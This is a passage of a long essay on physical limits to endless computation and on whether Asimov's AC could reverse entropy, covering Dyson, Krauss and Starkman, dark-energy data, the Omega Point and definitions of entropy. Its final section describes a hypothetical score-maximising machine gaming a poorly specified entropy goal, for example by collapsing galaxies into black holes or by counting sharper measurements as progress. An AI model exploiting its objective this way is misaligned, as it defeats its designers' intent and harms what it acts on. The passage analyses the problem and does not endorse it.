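Cooling alone isn't enough, because the creature must also get rid of its waste heat. As its temperature T drops, the heat it produces falls as T², but the most its electrons can radiate falls faster, as T³, so below some temperature it would warm itself up again. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks for only a fraction g of the time but radiates all the time. The heat it produces is then proportional to g × T² on average. If g falls in proportion to T, this also falls as T³, and the creature can continue to radiate its waste heat.

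Now let the temperature fall with time t as t^-p, where p is some positive number. Then g falls as t^-p too.

- Subjective time passes at a rate proportional to g × T, or t^-2p. Summed over an endless future, this is infinite if 2p is at most 1.
- Energy use is proportional to g × T², or t^-3p. Summed over an endless future, this is finite if 3p is greater than 1.

Both conditions hold when p is greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2. The creature then has infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

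With p = 0.4, for example, the creature spends half its remaining energy each time the universe becomes 32 times older. It does twice as much thinking in each stage as in the one before, because the energy needed per thought falls faster than the energy spent per stage. On Dyson's figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity would need less energy to last forever than the Sun gives off in a day. In the universe he assumed, the background radiation cools roughly as 1/t, so the surroundings would always be colder than the creature.

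### How the de Sitter temperature breaks the plan

Dyson's plan requires the surroundings to keep cooling without limit. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the plan fails if a cosmological constant is driving the universe's expansion.

In such a universe, space carries distant objects away at a speed proportional to their distance. At a distance of c/H, where c is the speed of light and H is the eventual constant rate of expansion, that speed reaches the speed of light. This is the de Sitter horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. Krauss and Starkman put it at about 18 billion light-years. The horizon also has a temperature, given by

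T = ħH / (2πk),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This de Sitter temperature is about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, although the exact value depends on which measurements and approximations go into H. As the radiation left over from the Big Bang fades, any object in empty space will settle at the de Sitter temperature and cool no further.

If temperature has a minimum, so does the energy needed for each moment of thought. Energy use is proportional to g × T², which is T times the rate at which subjective time passes, so the energy per moment is proportional to T and cannot approach zero. A finite energy store therefore allows only a finite number of thoughts, however the creature arranges its hibernation. Dyson put the entropy of one second of human awareness at about 10^23 bits. At that rate, the mass-energy of the Sun would sustain one human-like mind for about 5 × 10^76 moments, each lasting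 about 3 × 10^24 years by an outside clock.

Refrigeration wouldn't reduce the total energy the machine needs to erase a bit. Erasing the bit inside a compartment colder than the de Sitter temperature would take less energy, but the machine would then have to spend energy pumping the heat out into warmer surroundings. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total would be kT ln 2, where T is the de Sitter temperature, the same as without the compartment. The machine couldn't power itself with the horizon's radiation either. Krauss and Starkman point out that the radiation would warm a cold object, but cooling the object in the first place would take more free energy than the warming could return.

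### Finite energy, failing clocks and full memories

If dark energy weakens over time, the minimum temperature might disappear. Krauss and Starkman therefore give further arguments, which they apply to any universe that expands forever.

Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilisation could collect an infinite amount of energy, even if an infinite amount eventually came within view. Matter thins out as space expands, so the volume that each tonne of mining equipment could exploit per year would have to grow at least in proportion to the age of the universe. Short-range forces can't achieve this, and in most expanding universes the reach of gravity is limited too. In the exceptional case where gravity keeps assembling larger structures, these eventually collapse into black holes, and the mining equipment is lost with them. Krauss and Starkman reach the same result for background radiation and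 for cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy that might stretch across the universe.

A hibernating machine also needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and because it can't become simpler forever, it has a minimum working temperature. Any clock built from a finite number of particles will also eventually break because of a thermal or quantum accident, and if everyone is asleep, nobody can repair it. Backup clocks would postpone the failure. Avoiding it altogether would require the risk of failure per year to fall fast enough to make up for ever longer sleeps, and Krauss and Starkman see no way for a finite device to achieve that.

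Their remaining argument concerns memory. A civilisation with a finite amount of matter has finite storage. Once that storage is full, it must erase something to learn anything new or begin a new calculation, and erasing each bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Dyson had hoped to store a growing amount of information, for example in increasingly precise angles between receding stars, but with a cosmological constant those stars pass out of sight.

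Krauss and Starkman conclude that life would have to end, but only after more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, depending on the cosmology and on how much energy life needs. The upper figure is close to how long a black hole with the mass of a galaxy takes to evaporate. They allow one possible exception, which they consider much more speculative than the rest, that strong gravity might open a way into new universes.

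### How much a machine could compute

Landauer's limit turns any store of energy into a maximum number of erasures. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10^30 kilograms, and by E = mc² its mass-energy is about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. The background radiation is now at about 2.7 kelvin, where erasing a bit costs at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing one by the other gives

1.8 × 10^47 / (2.6 × 10^-23) ≈ 7 × 10^69 bits,

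which is the figure that Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, reach for one solar mass. At the de Sitter temperature each erasure is 10^30 times cheaper, so the same energy would erase about 7 × 10^99 bits. Whether a machine should therefore save its energy until the universe is colder is a matter of dispute.

Both totals assume that the machine converts all of the Sun's mass into usable energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of the mass. To get the rest, the machine would need something like a supply of tiny black holes, which absorb matter and emit its energy as radiation. The totals also assume that the machine erases each bit infinitely slowly, at exactly Landauer's limit, with no errors. Garner and Vedral noted that computers in 2016 used at least 100,000 times the limit.

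The larger total also requires the machine to store the energy without loss until the universe has cooled. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang were the only source of warmth, the universe would cool to the de Sitter temperature in about a trillion years. Ćirković and Radujkov expect cooling to take many orders of magnitude longer, because evaporating black holes and perhaps decaying protons will keep adding radiation.

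In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman consider how much energy could be collected from the whole reachable universe. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines that leaves today and spreads in every direction at almost the speed of light, converting the matter it meets into radiation and beaming it home. The machines can go only half the distance to the horizon, because radiation sent from farther away would never get back. They can therefore collect energy from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of space also stretches the returning radiation, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives.

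The total energy a machine could collect is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, the mass-energy of about 2 × 10^20 Suns. With that energy, a machine running at the de Sitter temperature could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits. It could avoid losing energy in transit by computing where it collects the energy and sending home only the answers, but each outpost would have limited time before it lost contact. Krauss and Starkman find that this scheme would process only about a sixth as many bits.

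Exponential growth would reach even this limit quickly. For decades, the power of computer chips doubled about every 18 months. Krauss and Starkman calculate that no civilisation could continue this trend for more than about 600 years, because 400 doublings from a single bit give about 2.6 × 10^120 bits.

### What reversible computation saves

These totals count erasures, and a machine can compute without erasing. An ordinary AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so discarding the inputs after that output destroys information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Bennett showed that any fixed computation can run using only reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input. The machine runs the program, saves every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program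 backwards, which removes the intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them instead of erasing them.

A reversible machine has no minimum energy use per step. It loses some energy to friction, but running more slowly can make the loss per step arbitrarily small. Some biological processes, such as copying DNA into RNA, come close to this. The 10^120 limit doesn't directly apply to a reversible machine, because it could take many more steps than the number of bits it can erase.

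Krauss and Starkman object that a finite machine that never erases anything can only reshuffle the same data. This is true, but it is a very weak limit for a large machine. A reversible machine with n bits of memory and no new input returns to its starting state after at most 2^n steps, which could be about 10^301 for only 1,000 bits.

Errors are a more serious problem. Bennett's idealised machines have perfect parts, but a real machine will sometimes slip into a wrong state. Heat can cause this, and so can quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross barriers they don't have the energy to climb. Over about 10^65 years, tunnelling would let even the atoms in solid rock change places. Running the machine slowly makes an error more likely at each step, because the step takes longer.

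The machine can find and correct an error, but the record of what went wrong is random. Running the program backwards can't clear that record, so the machine has to erase it. If an error occurs once in every 10^20 steps, recording which step it struck takes about 66 bits, so each correction requires at least 66 erasures. At the de Sitter temperature, the Sun's 7 × 10^99 erasures would then allow about 10^118 steps. That is far more than if the machine erased a bit at every step, but it is still finite. Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in its early stages, so how little erasure correction could require remains uncertain.

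A machine with AC's goal could use all those steps to look for a way around the second law. But each step would at best leave total entropy unchanged, and each correction would use up some of the machine's remaining free energy.

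## The view that the limit might be escaped

The limits on a machine's future computation depend on assumptions about the universe as a whole, and cosmologists are less sure of these than of thermodynamics. For example, the far future has a minimum temperature only if dark energy never fades away. Most proposals for escaping these limits therefore don't require violating the second law. They depend on either a universe in which entropy can keep rising forever without free energy running out, or a new universe that could replace this one.

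### Dark energy may be fading

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers measure how large this separation looks at different distances from us, and so at different times in the past, to work out how the universe has expanded.

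To test whether dark energy changes, they estimate w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands. The usual test lets w vary steadily with the size of the universe:

w = w_0 + w_a (1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w_0 is the present value of w, and w_a sets how much w has changed. García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, fit one recent combination of data with w_0 at about −0.80 and w_a at about −0.72. At w = −0.80, dark energy loses about 6 per cent of its density when the universe grows by 10 per cent.

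In March 2025 the DESI team announced that its first three years of data favour dark energy that changes over time. *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues, 2025) lists the significance of the result for each combination of data. When DESI's data are combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the significance is 3.1 sigma, meaning chance alone would produce so large a deviation about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery. Adding distances to supernovae, exploding stars of nearly standard brightness, changes the significance to 2.8 sigma with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8 with Union3, and 4.2 with the five-year catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile.

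The two higher figures have since fallen. A recalibration of the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue lowered one from 4.2 sigma to 3.2, and a revision of Union3 lowered the other from 3.8 to 3.4. Errors can enter when astronomers correct a supernova's brightness for the mass of its galaxy. *Union3.1* (2026) reports that 1,092 of the 2,087 supernovae in the original Union3 analysis had no explicit estimate of that mass.

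Other work from 2026 gives the optimists some support. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) uses the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, including how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. Combined with DESI's distances, these data differ from a cosmological constant by 2.3 sigma, and adding the radiation left over from the Big Bang raises this to 3.0. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tries five formulas for how w might change and finds differences of 2.1 to 3.7 sigma, depending on the formula and the supernova data used.

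Sceptics can point to how much the result depends on such choices. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis with the South Pole Telescope, finds that two of the three supernova catalogues now give less than 3 sigma. García-García and colleagues find that the significance falls from 3.2 to 2.4 sigma when they leave out some measurements of the polarisation of the Big Bang's radiation. They conclude that there is no clear evidence for either constant or changing dark energy.

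More data of the same kind may not settle whether dark energy is fading if the methods share an error. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes two prominent cosmologists who disagree. Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe is expanding differently than expected. George Efstathiou says the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and adds, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the full five-year analysis is due in 2027. As of late 2026, fading dark energy is a serious possibility but has not been established.

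### What fading would change

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) describes three possible futures. Dark energy might recover its strength, so that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. It might fade towards zero, so that the universe expands forever but ever more slowly. Or its density might become negative, and the universe would collapse.

The best case for a machine trying to think forever is that the universe's expansion rate, H, falls towards zero. The de Sitter temperature, which sets the minimum temperature, is proportional to the eventual value of H. That minimum would therefore disappear, and the energy needed to erase a bit could become arbitrarily small.

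Dark energy might also fade for a while and then level off. If its density settled at a millionth of today's value, the minimum temperature would be about a thousand times lower than if the density had stayed constant, because H would then be proportional to the square root of the density. A fixed store of energy would allow a thousand times as many erasures, but it would still run out.

Physicists cannot tell from present data which of these futures to expect. They usually model changing dark energy as a field that fills space and slowly rolls down a slope of energy, like a ball on a hill. García-García and colleagues show that the field has moved so little that very different slopes fit the observations equally well. Even if physicists confirmed that dark energy has weakened, that wouldn't show whether the slope ends above, at or below zero.

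Some physicists have nevertheless calculated when a collapse would come. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, combine a field of very light particles, called axions, with a negative cosmological constant. In their best fit, the field's energy density today is 2.33 times the universe's total and the constant's is −1.61 times, which add up to the observed 0.72 for dark energy. As the field loses energy, the constant comes to dominate. The expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances between galaxies are 1.69 times what they are now. The universe then contracts and ends about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33.3 billion years.

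That figure is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. Luu and colleagues get a lifespan of 40.3 billion years when they use the average values of the model's parameters instead of the best-fitting ones. The data are also consistent with a constant of zero, in which case there would be no collapse. Their fit relies on measurements from before the recalibration that weakened the case for changing dark energy.

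In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) use a field with a different energy slope, similar in shape to that of the Higgs field in particle physics. They report a 93.8 per cent probability of conditions that lead to collapse, made up of an 81.6 per cent probability that the field's potential energy is already negative and a 12.2 per cent probability that it will become so. But these figures assume that the model is correct, and they depend on which parameter values the team allowed at the start. In the best-fitting version of the model, the universe doesn't collapse. Gialamas and colleagues too used the older supernova data.

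For most goals on this scale, a collapse would be far worse than heat death. If it came in 20 billion years, the smallest stars would be only about 0.2 per cent of the way through their lifetimes, and no machine would have time to wait for the universe to cool.

### Thinking forever as the universe cools

Katherine Freese and William Kinney showed in *The ultimate fate of life in an accelerating universe* (2003) that acceleration alone doesn't rule out Freeman Dyson's plan for endless thought on a finite supply of energy. They replaced the cosmological constant with other causes of acceleration, including a field whose energy falls as the universe grows.

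Dyson's creature must cool faster than t^(-1/3), where t is time, to survive on finite energy. The horizon's temperature, and therefore H, must also fall faster than that, or the surroundings will end up warmer than the creature. Freese and Kinney consider fields whose energy varies as φ^n, where φ is the field's strength, and find that Dyson's plan works if n is less than −2. For example, H eventually falls as t^(-1/2) when n = −4, which is fast enough, but only as t^(-1/5) when n = −1, which is too slow for the creature to get rid of its heat.

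In these examples w moves towards −1 as the universe ages, but DESI's data hint that w is now moving away from −1. So even if that hint is confirmed, it would not support these models. Krauss and Starkman's objections about failing clocks and full memories also still apply.

Another proposal would give the machine an endless source of energy. In *Indefinite information processing in ever-expanding universes* (2003), John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik consider a universe that expands at slightly different rates in different directions. Expansion cools radiation by stretching its waves, so radiation travelling in the direction of faster expansion becomes colder, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. These differences shrink with time, but gravitational waves keep renewing them, and Barrow and Hervik find that a civilisation could process an infinite amount of information in total.

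This escape requires space to be infinite and to have no cosmological constant or other lasting repulsive force. Dark energy, if it persists, smooths out the differences that the proposed engine needs. If dark energy fades to nothing, a machine would still have to build collectors that keep working as the energy they gather becomes ever more dilute, the kind of task Krauss and Starkman think no civilisation could keep up.

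### Thinking forever before a collapse

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that intelligent life could do an infinite amount of thinking in the finite time before a collapsing universe ends. He called that end the Omega Point.

A collapsing universe gets hotter, so erasing a bit takes more and more energy. But a collapse is normally uneven. Radiation becomes hotter along the directions that shrink faster, and these temperature differences supply free energy. In a simple model where the unevenness dominates, the energy stored in it doubles each time the remaining time halves, while the average temperature rises by only about 26 per cent. If the machine can use a fixed share of that energy, each stage allows about 1.6 times as much computation as the stage before, although it lasts half as long. The remaining time halves infinitely many times before the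 end, so the total computation is infinite, and beings that thought ever faster would never experience a last moment.

Tipler's Omega Point requires a universe that collapses and is also finite, so that life can spread through all of it. Signals must also be able to cross the universe again and again, or its regions will lose contact with each other. Tipler proposes that life steer the collapse so that different directions take turns shrinking fastest and light can cross each of them in time. In their collapse models, Luu and colleagues and Gialamas and colleagues assume that space is flat, and in the simplest case flat space is infinite. Evidence for either model would therefore not be evidence for an Omega Point.

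Known physics also does not extend far enough to support an infinite total. Starting ten billion years before the end, about 200 halvings bring the remaining time down to the Planck time, roughly 10^-43 seconds, where existing theories of space and time stop working. Tipler's infinite total comes entirely from the halvings after that. Atoms and their nuclei would have broken up long before, so the computer would have to be made of something else. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He was judging the whole book, which also argues that the final computers will resurrect the dead.

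### Making or reaching a new universe

AC's last act in Asimov's story looks more like starting a new universe than repairing the old one. Physicists have asked whether anyone could create a universe deliberately, and they start from inflation, the theory that the universe grew enormously in its first fraction of a second. Inflation requires a state called a false vacuum, which has a very high energy density and negative pressure. As a false vacuum expands, its density stays the same, so its total energy grows. A tiny patch can still grow into a universe without a matching supply of energy from outside, because the negative energy of the gravitational field offsets the false vacuum's positive energy.

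The starting patch could therefore be small. Its mass would be between a few grams and tens of kilograms, under common assumptions about the energy at which inflation happened. But its density would have to be more than 10^50 times that of an atomic nucleus.

Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found a more basic problem in *An obstacle to creating a universe in the laboratory* (1987). The surroundings have a higher pressure than the patch, so they push its wall inwards, and the patch can't expand into them. It can grow only by making new space, connected to ours by a narrow throat that looks like a black hole from outside. Farhi and Guth used a theorem by Roger Penrose to show that a patch large enough to do this must have begun in a singularity, a point where density becomes infinite and general relativity fails. Nobody knows how to make the required kind of singularity, which resembles the Big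 Bang.

Their proof assumes that quantum effects don't matter and that the patch contains no exotic matter with negative energy. With Jemal Guven, they later examined whether a smaller patch, which needs no singularity, could jump to the larger size by quantum tunnelling. *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?* (1990) gave a plausible probability for the jump, but the calculation required a new kind of mathematical object, so they offered the result as a conjecture. The probability is also extremely small unless the energy density approaches the scale at which existing theories of gravity fail.

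Even a successful experiment might not help the machine. The throat connecting the new universe to ours would pinch off almost at once, leaving a small black hole that evaporates. Unless the machine could pass something through first, it would have created a universe it could never visit, observe or draw energy from.

Jaume Garriga, Viatcheslav Mukhanov, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin suggested a more modest aim in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* (2000). In many versions of inflation, new inflating regions keep appearing forever. Garriga and colleagues accept that every civilisation will die, but think one might leave its knowledge where a later civilisation in a new region could find it and pass it on. No one would have to create a universe, but new regions form extraordinarily rarely in any given place, and the record would have to survive the birth of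 one. Someone would also have to find and understand the record.

In *The Beginning and the End* (2014), the philosopher Clément Vidal proposes that the long-term purpose of intelligence is to create universes, which he calls "artificial cosmogenesis". A civilisation would first simulate many possible universes to learn which physical constants lead to stars and life, and would then try to make a real universe with suitable constants. Vidal builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's speculation that black holes produce new universes with slightly different constants, but he has intelligent life guide the process. He offers an aim and a research programme, but the obstacle that Farhi and Guth identified remains.

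### Waiting for the universe to start again

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, chance might eventually reverse the rise in entropy, which the machine can't do. The region inside the de Sitter horizon has a maximum entropy of about 10^122 times Boltzmann's constant, which corresponds to about e^(10^122) arrangements. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system confined to a limited range of states will return arbitrarily close to almost any starting state if it runs for long enough. If our region behaves like such a system, it will eventually return to something like its present condition.

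The wait for a recurrence would be around e^(10^122) years. A machine couldn't survive that long, because its free energy would run out long before then, and it couldn't shorten the wait. If a recurrence were guaranteed, a machine with AC's goal would be certain to see that goal achieved whatever it did, so the goal would give it no reason to act.

Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind saw a serious problem with this picture in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002). Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. At the de Sitter temperature, the chance of finding a one-kilogram object that has formed at random is about 1 in e^(2 × 10^69). A return to the low entropy of the early universe is far less likely, at about 1 in e^(10^122). Fluctuations would therefore produce isolated brains with false memories, which physicists call Boltzmann brains, vastly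 more often than another universe with a real history.

If almost all observers with our experiences were Boltzmann brains, we would probably be Boltzmann brains too. Our memories of telescopes and measurements would then be accidents, so we would have no reason to believe in the cosmological constant that led to this conclusion. Sean Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that nobody can consistently accept a theory that undermines its own evidence. Cosmologists who agree with him look for a reason the recurrences never happen.

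One such reason comes from string theory. In *De Sitter Vacua in String Theory* (2003), Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi found that a universe with positive dark energy would decay into a different state before it had time to recur. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that nothing changes in such a universe once it has fully settled down. Its quantum uncertainty describes what a measuring device would record, but no measuring devices remain. On either account, waiting would not restore the present universe.

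### Could enough knowledge find a way?

The physicist David Deutsch offers a general argument for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He claims that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Suppose that no law forbade some transformation, but nobody could achieve it however much they knew. The failure of every attempt would then be a regularity in nature that people could test and try to explain. Deutsch concludes that this regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the transformation would be forbidden after all.

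Deutsch's argument is a reasonable answer to someone who dismisses a project just because it is vast. Nobody has found a law against moving stars, so on his view we could move them given the right knowledge. But the argument doesn't help us decide which transformations the laws forbid. It also relies on a broad sense of "forbidden". No law specifically rules out visiting a particular distant galaxy, but the speed of light and the expansion of space put it out of reach, and Deutsch has to count that as a prohibition.

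Whether the second law forbids a fall in total entropy depends on how the law is stated. As a statement about probability, it doesn't strictly forbid such a fall, and an optimist could say that only the knowledge of how to cause one is missing.

Deutsch's own later work makes this reply difficult. *Constructor Theory* (2013) proposes expressing all of physics as statements about which tasks are possible. A task is possible if the laws of physics allow a device to perform it to any accuracy short of perfect and remain able to perform it again. A lucky fluctuation doesn't meet this standard, because no device causes it reliably. Maxwell's demon doesn't meet it either, because its memory fills up. Chiara Marletto's *Constructor theory of thermodynamics* (2016) uses these terms to state the second law exactly. A falling weight can warm a tank of water by turning a paddle, but no device can cool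 the water again if its only other effect is to raise a weight. This version of the second law forbids what AC was asked to do.

Restoring the whole universe poses a further difficulty. Deutsch's devices act on other things and remain unchanged themselves, but a machine that restored everything would also have to restore itself, including its record of how to do the job.

Deutsch's remaining hope is dark energy, which nobody yet understands. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he suggests that future people might harness it to go on creating knowledge forever, thinking more and more slowly as they collect it from greater distances. This looks hopeless if dark energy is a cosmological constant, because its energy is the same everywhere and an engine needs a difference in energy. A field that is still losing energy might provide one, but nobody has shown how to build an engine that uses it, and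 DESI has not yet shown that such a field exists.

### Which routes reverse entropy?

The routes differ in what would happen to entropy if they worked.

| Route | Total entropy | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy fades, then levels off | Rises to a higher maximum | Postpones the end |
| Endless cooling | Rises forever | Evades heat death, if clocks and memory can last |
| Energy from uneven expansion | Rises forever | Evades heat death |
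| Omega Point | Rises without limit before the collapse ends | Evades heat death |
| New universe | Keeps rising in the old universe | Evades heat death only for whatever gets through |
| Recurrence | Falls by chance | Reverses entropy, but the machine is gone and had no part in it |

Only recurrence lowers total entropy, and nothing the machine did would make it more likely. A machine that wanted to go on thinking could investigate several speculative routes, beginning by measuring dark energy more precisely. How much effort such slim chances deserve is a question for decision theory. A machine with AC's stricter goal of lowering total entropy would gain nothing from the routes that evade heat death, because total entropy rises in all of them. It could succeed only if the second law itself fails somewhere, and none of the evidence about dark energy suggests that it does.

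## The view that "reverse entropy" is not a well-defined goal

Some critics doubt that AC's strict goal of lowering total entropy is well defined, because physicists use the word "entropy" for several quantities. An engineer designing a steam turbine can ignore most of the differences between them, but for a machine working on the whole universe, the choice of quantity may determine whether it has succeeded.

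### An entropy that never changes

The entropy in the formula S = k ln W is coarse-grained entropy, which lumps together all the arrangements that look alike on a large scale. Fine-grained entropy leaves out the large-scale description and uses the probability p of each exact state of the system:

S = −k Σ p ln p

If M exact states are equally likely and all others are impossible, the sum comes to k ln M.

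The fine-grained entropy of an isolated system never changes. The laws of motion never merge two histories into one, so if M states are possible now, M will be possible in a trillion years. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, point out that this conflicts with Rudolf Clausius's 1865 statement that the entropy of the universe tends to a maximum. In quantum physics, an isolated system in a single definite state has a fine-grained entropy of zero, even after it reaches equilibrium. McGlynn (2025) lists this constancy among the things that still cause trouble for students and teachers.

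If AC's goal refers to fine-grained entropy, no action can achieve it. There is also nothing to reverse, because fine-grained entropy has never risen.

Coarse-grained entropy rises, but only relative to a choice of large-scale variables. Suppose a partition holds 100 gas molecules in the left half of a box. Someone removes it, and the gas spreads until 50 molecules are on each side. If we record positions only to the nearest half, the entropy depends on what we track.

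| What we track | Entropy before | Entropy after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of molecules in each half | 0 | about 67k | Entropy rose |
| Only the number in the whole box | about 69k | about 69k | Unchanged |
| Which half each molecule is in | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |

The molecules do the same thing in every row. A machine that pushed them all back to the left would reverse the rise in the top row but achieve nothing by the other counts.

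### Who chooses the variables?

Goldstein and colleagues think coarse-grained entropy is the right one for the second law, and that the choice of variables causes few problems. Heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars, where nobody is tracking anything. In one of their examples, an isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and an observer doesn't know whether it is on. Ten minutes later the room's entropy is either high, because the battery has warmed the air, or as low as before. The observer's probabilities give a value in between, which is wrong in both cases.

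Goldstein and colleagues accept that "looking the same on a large scale" has no unique definition, but they argue that the choice of definition matters less as the number of molecules grows. For a thin gas with very many molecules, the entropy is almost the same wherever we draw the boundaries between regions.

*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) gives a harder case. It imagines two kinds of argon that differ only in that one dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Half a mole of each kind mixes. A chemist today would calculate no change in entropy, because argon has mixed with argon, but a later chemist who has whifnium would calculate a rise of about 5.8 joules per kelvin, because two different gases have mixed. The two chemists could get these different answers even if every atom followed exactly the same path.

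Jaynes holds that neither chemist is mistaken. The later chemist could have obtained about 1,700 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature, using pistons that let only one kind of argon through. Today's chemist cannot do that, and the smaller list of variables correctly predicts everything they can do. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, a teaching paper from 2001, concludes that a system has many entropies and that "there is no such thing as the entropy of a system".

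The disagreement between the two chemists grows in proportion to the amount of gas, so it doesn't disappear when there are many molecules. Using the longest available list of variables doesn't settle it either, because Jaynes thinks there is always another variable that nobody has yet controlled. The list also has to leave out some details, since a list of every detail would allow only one arrangement before and one after, and there would be no rise in entropy to reverse.

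*Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) argues that the choice of variables isn't arbitrary, because the way one part of the world interacts with the rest determines which variables matter to it. The low entropy of the past could then be a fact about our own relation to the universe. Reversing entropy would have a definite meaning, but only relative to a particular part of the universe, and the proposal rests on a conjecture. For gases, stars and radiation, physicists mostly agree in practice about which variables to use. The objection therefore shows that AC's goal is incomplete until someone specifies the variables, but not that it is meaningless.

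### What belongs in the total

Even with an agreed list, "the entropy of the universe" needs a boundary. If space is infinite, the total is probably infinite too, and removing any finite amount would leave it infinite. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) describes two ways to get a finite total. One counts the entropy in a region that expands with space, such as the part of the universe we can now observe. The other counts the entropy of everything inside the de Sitter horizon, plus an entropy for the horizon itself, proportional to its area.

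| What we count | Entropy today, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Stars in the observable universe | 9.5 × 10^80 |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10^81 |
| Light, mostly left over from the Big Bang | 5.4 × 10^89 |
| Black holes of stellar mass | about 6 × 10^97 |
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10^104 |
| The de Sitter horizon | 2.6 × 10^122 |

Asimov's characters worry about the stars, which contribute very little of the observable universe's entropy. If a machine removed all the entropy of every star and gas cloud in the observable universe, the total would fall by less than one part in 10^22. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so one black hole of a billion solar masses has about 200,000 times as much entropy as all the light in the observable universe.

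Suppose AC's utility function requires a fall of 10^100 k, which sounds ambitious enough.

- If only stars, gas and light count, the target is far more than the entropy they now have, so there isn't enough to remove.
- If black holes count, and the region is the space inside the horizon but not the horizon itself, the machine can simply wait. That region now contains about 1.2 × 10^103 k, and almost all of it will leave as the expansion of space carries other galaxies away.
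- If the horizon counts as well, its growth makes up for everything that leaves. The total keeps rising towards a maximum, and the second law stands in the way again.

If the total includes the horizon's entropy, the machine could hardly measure its progress, because the uncertainty in Egan and Lineweaver's figure for the horizon is more than 10^18 times the entropy of everything inside it. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) narrows the estimate to (2.99 ± 0.03) × 10^122 k, but the uncertainty is still more than 10^17 times the interior's entropy. This estimate also assumes that dark energy never changes. If dark energy fades away, the horizon might not exist, and the total would lose its largest term even if no one did anything.

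It is also doubtful whether the horizon's entropy should be counted together with a gas's. Egan and Lineweaver warn that it may be an upper bound on the entropy the interior could hold, and so a large overestimate of the actual entropy. Nobody has a general formula for the entropy of gravity, and *Biocosmology* (2022) describes black holes as the only case in which it is known. Roger Penrose's measure, based on the part of space-time curvature that clumps of matter produce, is still only a proposal. Profumo and colleagues call finding a good general definition of entropy an unsolved problem.

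### Succeeding cheaply

A machine that maximises a score has no reason to prefer what its designers meant over what they wrote, even if it fully understands the difference, because its utility function contains only the written version.

A designer could easily make the mistake of defining low entropy as unevenness, because entropy rises when gas in a box spreads out evenly. But when gravity pulls matter into clumps, total entropy also rises. A machine given this definition could score well by collapsing whole galaxies into black holes, which would produce about as much entropy as anything it could do.

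Other definitions refer to what an observer can measure. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) develops a classical counterpart of "observational entropy", which depends on the large-scale measurements an observer can make. If the goal used the machine's own measurements, switching to a better microscope would count as progress. For the 100 molecules spread through the box, finding out which half each one is in would reduce the entropy from 67k to zero without moving any of them. As with Maxwell's demon, the missing entropy would be in the machine's memory, so a careful designer would include the memory in the total.

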